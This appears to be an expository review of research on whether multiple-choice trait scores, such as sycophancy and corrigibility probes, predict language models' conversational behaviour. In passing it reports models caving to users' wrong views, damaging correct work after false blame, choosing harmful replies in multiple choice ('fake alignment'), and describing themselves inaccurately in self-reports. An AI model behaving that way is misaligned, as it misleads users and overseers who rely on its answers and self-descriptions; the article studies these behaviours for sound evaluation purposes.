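# Do changes in multiple-choice trait scores predict how language models behave in conversation?

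## Trait scores, and four things "predict" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In research on these models, a trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), caution or agreeableness. The word doesn't imply that a model has inner experience. Some researchers say "propensity" instead, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes a propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from a capability, which is what it can do. For example, a model may be able to contradict users but rarely do it. Having less of a trait isn't always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) models success on a task as most likely when a propensity falls inside an "ideal band",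 and less likely when there is too little or too much of it.

Developers want to know a model's traits before releasing it, and whether a change to the model has improved them. Conversations are slow to collect and hard to grade, so researchers use trait probes. A trait probe is one or more questions, with a rule that turns the model's answers into a score for the trait. The kind that takes the least effort to run is the multiple-choice probe, which supplies fixed answers and records which one the model chooses. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a few hundred such questions, alter the model, ask them again and report the difference. Whether that difference predicts how the model behaves in conversation is a separate question, and a harder one than it looks, partly because researchers use "predict" to mean at least four different things.

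### One item in four formats

Take an invented user, Dana, who holds a mistaken view about statistics:

> I have run a letting agency for twenty years, and I think the mean is the only honest way to report rents. A few flats in our town cost far more than the rest. Which figure best describes a typical rent?
>
> (A) The mean
>
> (B) The median

The expensive flats raise the mean, so the median (the middle rent) is the better answer and A is the sycophantic one. Without the two options, the item becomes an open question. The model can recommend the median bluntly, recommend it after a paragraph of praise for Dana's experience, suggest printing both figures, or go off topic without answering.

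A third version is a conversation with pushback. Dana asks her question without giving an opinion, the model recommends the median, and she objects. The score records whether the model then abandons its correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran SycEval, an existing test of this kind, on questions of mathematics and medicine. SycEval's objections escalate through four levels, from simple disagreement to an appeal to a citation. Details of the template matter a good deal. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that moving an output-format instruction changed how often models abandoned correct answers, whatever the wording.

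Finally, Dana might give the model access to her files, including a script that correctly computes the median rent, and complain that the script has ruined her figures. The outcome to predict is now what the model does to the script. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 365 tasks in which a message falsely blames correct work. It scores what the agent says separately from what it does, with one category for an agent that accepts the blame but leaves the work alone and another for an agent that damages the work without accepting blame. A related benchmark, *XYEval* (2026), rewrites existing agent tasks so that the user offers plausible but mistaken advice.

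All four versions are called sycophancy, but it is not at all obvious that one tendency determines the answers to all of them.

### Where the items come from

Many of the multiple-choice items in use today go back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to generate behavioral tests in bulk. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), their main finding on sycophancy was that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer.

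Each sycophancy item gives a short user profile that expresses an opinion, followed by a forced choice. The questions come from a survey of philosophers, a survey of researchers in natural language processing and a political quiz by the Pew Research Center. The collection also has persona items, which are statements that the model accepts or rejects with a yes or no, on topics such as conscientiousness or the desire to create allies. Another part covers risks from advanced AI. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reprints an item from this part, in which the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and is asked whether it consents.

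Researchers still use these items. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 from each of the three sycophancy sets, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the persona statements to test whether its method works.

On opinion items, a model can agree with a user because it would have given that answer anyway. The usual remedy is to balance the opinions users hold. The political sample in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* has 141 conservative and 159 liberal profiles, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would match the user in only 53% of cases. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) adds questions with a right answer, such as whether a film review is positive. On these, it counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user is wrong. Dana's item is of this second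 type.

### From logits to a score

Before a model produces a token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. For a two-option item, only two logits enter the score: z+, for the answer that displays the trait, and z−, for the answer that does not. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turns them into a probability with a standard formula:

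p = exp(z+) / (exp(z+) + exp(z−))

The trait score is the average of p over all items, and the effect of an intervention is the score after it minus the score before. The meaning of an answer determines whether it gets the plus sign, regardless of its letter.

Dividing through by exp(z+) gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = z+ − z−. Suppose d is 0.4 on Dana's item. Then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so p is 1/1.67, or about 0.60. If an intervention raises d to 1.4, exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, so p is 1/1.25, or about 0.80. The item's score has gone up by 20 percentage points.

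A one-unit increase in d changes p much less when the model already strongly favors one option. For example, a rise in d from 3 to 4 moves p only from 0.95 to 0.98. The same intervention on the same item can also count as a large effect or as none, depending on the scoring rule. In the worked case, a researcher who recorded only the more probable option would have seen no change, since A was ahead both before and after.

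The formula also leaves out every token except the two it compares. If a model would nearly always open its reply with "It depends", the score depends only on the small probability left for A and B.

### Scoring free text with a judge model

An open-ended response has no such pair of logits, so most recent studies use a judge model to score it. The judge is a second language model that receives the question, the response and a written rubric, and returns a score. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate on a ten-point scale how much of the trait each response displayed. Raj used a scale from 0 to 4 and hid from the judge which model had written the response and under what condition. Rubrics can also use yes-or-no questions. To score advice, Yang and colleagues had a judge decide whether each response emotionally validated the user, whether it avoided direct guidance and whether it accepted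 the user's premise.

A judge can also compare answers instead of marking them. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, showed their judge two answers to the same personal dilemma and asked which gave the riskier advice. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to many such verdicts. It gives each language model a strength s and sets the probability that language model i's answer is riskier than language model j's at exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)). This is the same two-option formula as before, applied to language models instead of answers.

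Researchers can partly test how far to trust a judge. When Fish and colleagues replaced their judge with two others, the resulting rankings of models correlated with the original at 0.96 or more. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, though judges can share a bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, concluded that repeating a judgment makes the marks more consistent but not more valid. Comparing a judge with people is the better check. Mao and colleagues found that their judge matched expert labels in 85.0% of audited runs on whether the agent had accepted the blame. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, rated thousands of conversations by machine and report a strong correlation with the ratings of human assistants. Raj did not compare his judge with human raters, so his free-text results deserve a little less weight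 than his multiple-choice ones.

The format of a question and the method of scoring it are separate choices. Yang and colleagues give the model the two answer options from the Perez items, but let it reply in text and have a judge decide which one it chose. Their "Perez score" is therefore a different quantity from one computed from logits.

### Three ways to move a score

An intervention is any deliberate change meant to shift a trait. Prompting uses text, usually in the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before a conversation. Steering adds a steering vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Training changes the model's weights, either by fine-tuning on a small targeted dataset or, earlier in development, by midtraining on documents.

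Panickssery and colleagues tried all three on Llama 2, a family of open models. One of the traits they tested was corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction or modification. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with a prompt, 0.83 with steering and 0.93 with both. But in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting did better than steering overall, although steering could match it when the target behavior was broad.

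### Four claims under one word

When a paper reports that multiple-choice scores "predict" conversational behavior, the most literal reading is that the two formats give the same level. For example, a model that sides with the user in 60% of multiple-choice items would also do so in 60% of its free-text replies. Anyone who uses a score to forecast how often a behavior will occur relies on this reading. A correlation cannot show that the levels match, because adding 0.3 to every score in one format leaves the correlation unchanged. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) therefore reports the average absolute gap between two sets of scores alongside their correlation.

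A weaker claim is that the two formats rank models in the same order. This is enough for a customer who is choosing between models and does not care about exact frequencies. Fish and colleagues tested a version of it on 29 models. Scores on risk questionnaires written for humans predicted how risky the models' written advice was, but choices between lotteries and sure payments, which are also short answers, did not.

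Researchers can also test whether the formats rank situations in the same order within a single model. Huang and colleagues had eight models judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, sometimes by picking a letter and sometimes by writing a free sentence. Within a given model and language, the two sets of story scores had a median correlation of 0.92. Some of that agreement is expected, because the stories range from harmless acts to clear violations and every model can tell those apart. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, varied the system prompt and sampling settings of 11 models and compared each model's stated intentions with its later behavior. For sycophancy, the within-model correlation was 0.47 when the model stated its intentions and acted in the same conversation, but it fell sharply when these took place in separate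 conversations.

The remaining claim, transfer, is that when an intervention shifts a model's multiple-choice score, its free text shifts in the same way. None of the other claims implies this. The invented numbers below show three models before and after the same intervention. Each score is the share of answers that side with the user.

| Model | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Free text, before | Free text, after |
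|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Both formats put the models in the order A, B, C before and after the intervention. Before the intervention, the correlation across models is perfect, and each extra 0.10 in multiple choice goes with an extra 0.10 in free text. A researcher who fitted a line through those three points would expect the intervention to raise free-text sycophancy by 0.20, but the average change is zero.

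The two formats can rank models similarly even when a change in one doesn't carry over to the other. Models differ in their data, their size and their whole course of training, and these differences may well push scores in both formats the same way. An intervention can act on something much narrower, such as a readiness to pick the option that begins with "I agree". Similarly, taller adults weigh more on average, but platform shoes make a person taller without changing their body weight. The reverse can also happen. If every model had its own fixed gap between the two formats, the rankings could disagree completely while every change carried over in full.

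Anyone who offers a changed score as proof that a model behaves better is claiming transfer. Agreement in level, or in the ranking of models or situations, is indirect evidence for transfer because it makes it more plausible that both formats reflect a common tendency, which an intervention might then affect. It does not show that any particular intervention has affected that tendency.

Real data can look like the table, or worse. Yang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model, from the end of supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) to its final release. Its score on the Perez opinion items rose from 84.8% to 93.5%, while the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pushback fell from 50.9% to 45.7%. The later training therefore made the model look more sycophantic on the opinion items but less sycophantic under pushback. This is weak evidence against transfer between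 formats, because the two tests also differ in subject matter. The opinion items cover politics and philosophy, while the pushback test covers mathematics and medicine. A clean test would put the same content to the same model in both formats, before and after the intervention.

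## The same question asked as multiple choice and as free text

The simplest way to learn how much format matters is to ask the same question and change only how the model has to answer. Researchers have run such comparisons since at least 2023. Nearly all test a model once in each format, with no intervention in between. They can show whether score levels and rankings agree across formats, but they give only indirect evidence about whether a change in one format carries over to the other.

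### Early comparisons

The smallest change keeps the answer options and alters only how the researcher reads the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six open chat models 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys. They recorded which option letter was most probable as the first token of the reply, then let the model write its full reply and used a classifier to identify which option the reply gave. The two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain a good part of this, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions in text, but the methods also disagreed on many questions that the models did answer.

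*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) removed the answer options from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The quiz normally offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Ten of 12 earlier papers that gave language models the quiz forced them to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues instead showed ten models the options without requiring a choice, four never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

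The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition, using ten different wordings in each format. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. Both models were also unstable within multiple choice: GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions when only the wording of the request changed. But random instability would have produced changes in both directions. More likely, these models tend to agree when given a scale and to criticize when writing an essay. The researchers labeled a sample of 200 free-text answers by hand, and 79% disagreed with the proposition. Some of the apparent political shift between formats may therefore have little to do with politics.

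In tests of safety, models did better in free text than in multiple choice. For *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote open questions, such as how to pick the lock on a neighbor's door. They made a multiple-choice version of each by pairing a safe reply with a harmful one from a model whose safeguards they had bypassed. All 14 chat models were safe on at least 85% of the open questions, but several did far worse when choosing between the two replies. Baichuan2-13B, for example, scored 100% in free text and 45% in multiple choice. On 100 science questions, the average gap between formats was only about 5 percentage points. The researchers concluded that many models had memorized a safe style of answer without learning what makes an answer safe, which they called "fake alignment".

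The paper's scoring rule weakens that conclusion. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose the correct answer in every order the options were presented, so a model that always picked the first option would score zero however well it understood safety. The paper describes no such rule for the science questions.

The same paper includes a small test of whether training on free-text answers changes multiple-choice answers. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give the safe replies to the open questions, and both then scored 100% in free text. In multiple choice, ChatGLM2 rose from 17% to 29% and MOSS fell from 11% to 7%. The researchers judged these changes almost negligible. That seems right for MOSS, but ChatGLM2 gained 12 points in multiple choice after gaining only 15 in free text, which is not clearly a failure to transfer.

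They proposed fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions built in the same way from a separate safety dataset. Afterwards, nearly all of the five models they trained scored above 80% on a measure that credits a question only when the model is safe in both formats. Free-text scores were already close to their ceiling, so most of the gain must have come from multiple choice. The result shows that models can learn the format they were bad at, but it provides little evidence on whether multiple-choice training makes free text safer. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) pursues a related remedy by training on several formats.

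### Comparisons since 2025

The models in these early studies are now several generations old, and later researchers have also used finer measures than the share of matching answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, estimated how strongly models from five open families favored each of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. Their main source was DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two actions, each with a list of the values it serves.

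In the short format, the model replied only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Nair and Wang turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. Every value starts at 25 and gains points when the model picks an action that supports it. In their example, the model picks the action supporting honesty in two dilemmas, and honesty ends at 29.5. It picks the action supporting compassion in one dilemma and rejects it in another, and compassion ends at 20.6. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred. Values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

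The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and alignment training (the stage that fits a model to human preferences) raised the correlations modestly. This is weaker evidence against short answers than it seems. Lists of five arguments also agreed poorly with lists of 10 or 20, so part of the inconsistency has nothing to do with answer options. Short answers also record a decision, while lists record the order of arguments, so a model could decide to tell a friend the truth and still open its list with an argument from compassion.

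In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) matched the formats more closely. They gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations and had each one rate possible responses individually, choose between pairs of responses, and write its own. They then ranked ten broad values by how much the answers in each format favored them. In the 17 configurations with complete data, ratings and choices agreed with each other (median rank correlation 0.73) more than either agreed with free text (0.43 for ratings and 0.50 for choices). The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because their main tool for detecting values in text found none in nearly half of the free-text answers. An inaccurate tool would lower both free-text correlations even if the models were perfectly consistent across formats.

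Other results are more favorable to multiple choice. Moore, Deshpande and Yang tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* and found them relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The literature review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reports that researchers disagree even about the direction in which forced choice distorts scores. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Nair and Wang, for instance, found that models' long answers were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on contentious public issues.

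The best recent comparison of the two formats on commercial systems measures accuracy rather than a trait. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC stories. On 850 paired items, the chatbots got 86.9% right when given five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% right in free text, depending on which judge model marked the answers. The loss ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The six ranked the same in both formats, so the multiple-choice scores correctly identified the most accurate chatbot, but they understated how often each would be wrong in free text.

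Trait scores may not agree across formats as well as scores on factual questions do. Factual questions have right answers, and a model that is good at finding them has an advantage in any format. On questions of opinion, even the ranking of models can change with the format. Of the three models tested in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B came closest to human answers when models had to pick one option and was furthest from them on rating scales.

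### Why the formats come apart

The two scores can differ for several reasons. Dana's question about typical rents, with the mean as option A and the median as option B, can illustrate each one.

Models often favor a letter or a position regardless of what the option says. Suppose the content alone gives a logit difference d of −0.5, a slight lean toward the median, and a habit adds 1 to the logit of whichever option is labeled A. If the mean is option A, d becomes 0.5 and the sycophancy score is 0.62. If the median is option A, d becomes −1.5 and the score is 0.18. Averaging the two scores gives 0.40, close to the 0.38 that the content would produce without the habit. Researchers who use a single order can't tell the habit from the trait, and an intervention that changes only the habit will look like a change in the trait.

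Models often favor an option because of its position or letter. Chetvergov and colleagues found that position affected choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for the test, moving the rate of choosing the first option by up to 16 points. A single sample question can also create a preference for one letter. When Wang, Ma and colleagues added one whose answer was C, the largest Llama 2 model put C first about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was simply told to start with a letter. Free-text questions have no lettered options, so this effect has no equivalent in conversation.

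A model might also not think of the median when asked an open question, but it only has to recognize it when the median is listed as an option. The news comparison suggests how large this effect can be. If a chatbot knew a share k of the answers and guessed blindly among five options on the rest, its score would be k + (1 − k)/5. A score of 86.9% implies that k is about 84%, so blind guessing explains only about 3 of the 16 points lost in free response. Most of the other 13 or so points presumably come from information in the options, including hints about what to search for.

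The reverse also happens, because the list may leave out what the model would have said. Dana's item has no option for printing both figures, so a model that would print both may pick the least wrong option instead. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* notes this problem in earlier work on multiple-choice tests. Chetvergov and colleagues tested something close to this by offering models their own earlier free answer alongside the prepared ones. On a scale from −1 (always the prepared answer) to 1 (always the model's own), the median preference was 0.79. This result fits the idea that forced choices differ from free text partly because the preferred answer is missing, though models may simply favor their own style.

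A forced choice also leaves no room to refuse or hedge. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers that models gave when they were free not to choose. In 95 the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides, but only 6 were outright refusals. Forcing a choice turns all of these into "agree" or "disagree", so the score can indicate a firm stance that users would never see. An intervention can also make a model hedge less often without changing which side it favors, and a forced-choice score would not show that change. However, hedging can't explain most of the reversals that Röttger and colleagues found between formats, because they demanded a clear stance in free text too.

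A logit score counts only the option letters, so it can also rest on replies that the model would almost never give. Suppose the model would begin its reply with A 0.3% of the time, with B 0.1% of the time, and with ordinary prose otherwise. The score is then 0.75. If an intervention swaps the two small percentages, the score falls 50 points, to 0.25, yet 99.6% of replies would still open with prose, and the score doesn't measure what that prose recommends. Wang, Ma and colleagues saw an extreme case on a standard knowledge test. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in one section on moral scenarios when it replied in text, but its first-token probabilities still gave it a score for that section.

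Finally, free text lets a model reason before it commits itself. A first-token score measures the probability of an answer with no reasoning written down. In free text, the probability of a final answer a is an average over all the passages r that the model might write first:

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

If the model usually starts by explaining that a few expensive flats pull up the mean, it will probably go on to recommend the median, even if it would have chosen A when answering immediately. If it usually starts by praising Dana's 20 years of experience, that opening may push it toward her view. The gap between the two formats can therefore be in either direction. None of these comparisons isolates this effect, which should be smaller when the model also reasons at length before choosing a letter.

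### Shared machinery inside the model

These differences would matter less if both formats drew on the same internal process, and good evidence suggests that they do for one kind of sycophancy. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They collected factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong answer. For each question, they ran the model with and without the user's opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer.

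If Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the user's answer, the effect of a head is

(Δ after copying − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

A value of 0 means copying the head's output changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of heads in the earlier layers had large effects. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy on multiple-choice questions and lowered accuracy only slightly.

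The researchers repeated the copying experiment on trivia questions without options. Across the early heads, the effects in the two formats correlated at r = 0.85, and 8 of the 10 strongest heads were the same. Changing the kind of pressure made a much bigger difference than removing the options. When the user only expressed doubt and asked if the model was sure, without suggesting another answer, the correlation with the original multiple-choice setting fell to 0.27 and only 4 of the top 10 heads matched. This may help explain why Tülu 3 could become more sycophantic on opinion items while yielding to pushback less often, though nobody has looked for these heads in that model.

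An intervention on the shared heads has a reasonable chance of affecting answers in both formats, which makes transfer more plausible for this trait. The model may still be more sycophantic in one format than in the other. The formula above divides each head's effect by the total effect of the opinion, so the correlation shows that the same heads matter most in both formats but doesn't measure how strongly the opinion affects the answers in either.

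The same attention heads can shift the logits toward the user's opinion by the same amount in both formats, yet change the answer much more often in one. Suppose the user's opinion adds 2 to the logit difference in favor of the wrong answer. If that difference starts at −1 in multiple choice, the probability of the wrong answer, compared with the right one, rises from 0.27 to 0.73. If it starts at −4 in free text, the probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.12. The model would then usually give in to the user in multiple choice but rarely in free text.

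Later processing can also differ between the two formats. Chen and colleagues found that the early heads seem to carry a pointer to the answer the user prefers, which later layers turn into an answer. Those layers select from a short list in multiple choice but have to produce the wording in free text.

The trivia test also covered only a narrow kind of free text. The researchers used only questions on which the model had already given in to the user, and they reported no overall rate of sycophancy for trivia, so we can't tell from their data whether sycophancy was as common there as in multiple choice. They measured the first token of a short answer, which leaves out hedging and any reasoning before the answer. A full reply to Dana could begin by agreeing with her and still end by recommending the median.

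## Questionnaire scores compared with behavior across models

An even quicker way to measure a trait is to have the model rate itself. In a self-report questionnaire, the model rates its agreement with statements such as "I agree with users even when I think they are mistaken", often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The rating is still a multiple-choice answer, but the item no longer includes Dana or her rents, so the model has to describe how it treats people like her in general.

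Most researchers have borrowed their questionnaires from human psychology, especially those for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Several teams have since compared the models' answers with their behavior. They mostly found weak links, though they disagree about why, and some of the behavior they measured also consisted of short answers.

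### The Personality Illusion

Much of this work responds to *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), which covers 18 models. Its behavioral tests used the 12 with instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), which ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of the 12 repeatedly answered Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires under different system prompts and sampling settings.

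The researchers adapted their behavioral tasks from psychology experiments. To measure risk-taking, they asked the model how many of 32 cards it would turn over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. To measure social bias, they had it pair names from different social groups with good or bad words. The honesty tasks compared the model's confidence in factual answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reconsidered those answers. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and was scored on whether it switched sides.

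The expected associations came from research on people, which has found, for example, that more agreeable people tend to conform more and that people with better self-regulation take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, with Qwen3 235B matching the human direction in 82% of cases and GPT-4o in 68%, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

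The self-reports may still have carried some information, perhaps in directions that nobody could have predicted from human psychology. If they had no relation to behavior, about 5% of the links should have passed the usual significance test, but 24% did. The main analysis also looked within each model, where the only variation came from prompts, sampling settings and repeated runs. If these barely change how a model describes itself, there is little variation in its self-reports to compare with its behavior.

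The persona experiment bears more directly on transfer. Han and colleagues added a system prompt describing the model as agreeable, in three different styles, and measured how well each score distinguished runs with the persona from runs without it. In their headline comparison, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. At least one style of persona had a small but detectable link with sycophancy. A second persona, built around self-regulation, raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

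So an intervention can change a questionnaire score a lot without changing the behavior the score is supposed to predict. But the personas consisted largely of trait words, which a model can easily repeat when it answers a questionnaire about the same trait. Agreeableness also covers more than giving way on moral dilemmas. A model told to be agreeable might have become warmer in conversation, which this experiment did not test.

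### A questionnaire made for language models

Human questionnaires may be the wrong instrument for language models. Models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers, and Big Five questionnaires have no items about either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this objection with 300 new items about behaviors known to vary among models, giving each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

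He then applied factor analysis, a method that groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to the 240 rating items. This produced five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Scores on the items within each factor agreed closely, and each model's profile was nearly the same when the questionnaire was repeated.

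The behavior data come from 2,500 free-text replies that the models wrote to 20 ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations across the 25 models were as follows.

| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judge models | Humans and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
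| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings. Noise in those ratings explains some, but not most, of the weak correlation. The highest correlation expected between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of about 0.79. The actual correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

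Verbosity was the only factor on which questionnaire scores and human ratings converged. Its human ratings were much less reliable (0.31), which limits the possible correlation to about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71% of that limit, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The questionnaire items cover disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and the raters may have noticed these rather than length.

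The most instructive result is for responsiveness, where questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with judge models' ratings. Those ratings alone would have suggested that the questionnaire worked. The correlation with human ratings of replies from the same set was only 0.18, or 0.26 after correcting for noise in both measures.

One explanation is that judge models and self-reports share something that human ratings lack, such as a common idea of how a good assistant presents itself. If all three measures reflected a single trait, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is only 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons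 he made. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the link between self-reports and judge ratings.

This is another reason to check judge models against human raters, though it doesn't prove that the judges are biased toward self-reports.

A questionnaire about the right behaviors still failed to predict four of the five factors, which is fairly good evidence against the objection. The result doesn't show whether the problem is self-description or the rating format. Contreras also wrote 60 items that each describe a situation and offer four possible responses. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the rating items about the same topics (average correlation −0.07), so even two short-answer formats gave different results.

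### Asking about the exact behavior, in the same conversation

A questionnaire can also fail to predict behavior because it is too general. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above about 0.2. Intentions predict specific behavior better, and psychologists often measure them with questionnaires based on the theory of planned behavior, which cover one action in one setting. For example, psychologists might ask whether a person intends to turn cards over carefully in a certain game, rather than whether the person is cautious.

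Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *The Personality Illusion*, adapted this approach to the same four kinds of task. When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, stated intentions and attitudes correlated with behavior at an average of 0.40 on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. This is within the range of 0.25 to 0.50 that they take from studies of people. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five trait for each task correlated with behavior at no more than 0.07.

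The comparison with people is loose because the human figures describe differences between individuals, while the model figures describe differences between runs of one model under varied settings. The average also leaves out implicit bias, where the link was negative. Still, the result shows that at least some of the earlier failure came from asking vague questions.

In separate conversations with the same settings but no shared text, the link between questionnaire scores and behavior weakened sharply for sycophancy but changed much less for the other traits.

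| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy link apparently vanished because the questionnaire acted partly as a prompt and changed the models' behavior. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent across the two arrangements (0.59), but sycophantic behavior was not (−0.02). Each version of the questionnaire asked the model to evaluate a policy, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated, though nothing told them to.

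Dana will not give the model a questionnaire before talking to it, so even a high correlation is weak evidence of how the model will treat her if the questionnaire and the behavior test shared a conversation. Such a correlation could also mislead a developer who is testing an intervention, because a change in the score might reflect a change in how strongly the questionnaire primes the model. Running the questionnaire and the behavior test in separate conversations avoids this problem.

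The links for honesty and implicit bias held up better, probably because training fixes those behaviors more firmly than a few lines of conversation can. Oddly, when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its word pairings were more stereotyped in either arrangement, though this link is still usable. These averages hide large differences between models. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link when the conversations were separate.

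### Turning questionnaire items into situations

These experiments measured behavior as a number of cards, a confidence rating or a choice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead compared self-reports with written advice. The researchers started from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and first reworded each item as a statement about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should try to see the other person's side.

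A language model then turned each statement into 16 situational judgment tests, which are realistic dilemmas in which one action fits the statement and another opposes it. After three people had checked each dilemma, 2,262 remained. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The 25 models were instructed to recommend a single action and answered in free text. A judge model then matched each answer to one of the two actions. The researchers checked 100 of the matches by hand and agreed with all of them.

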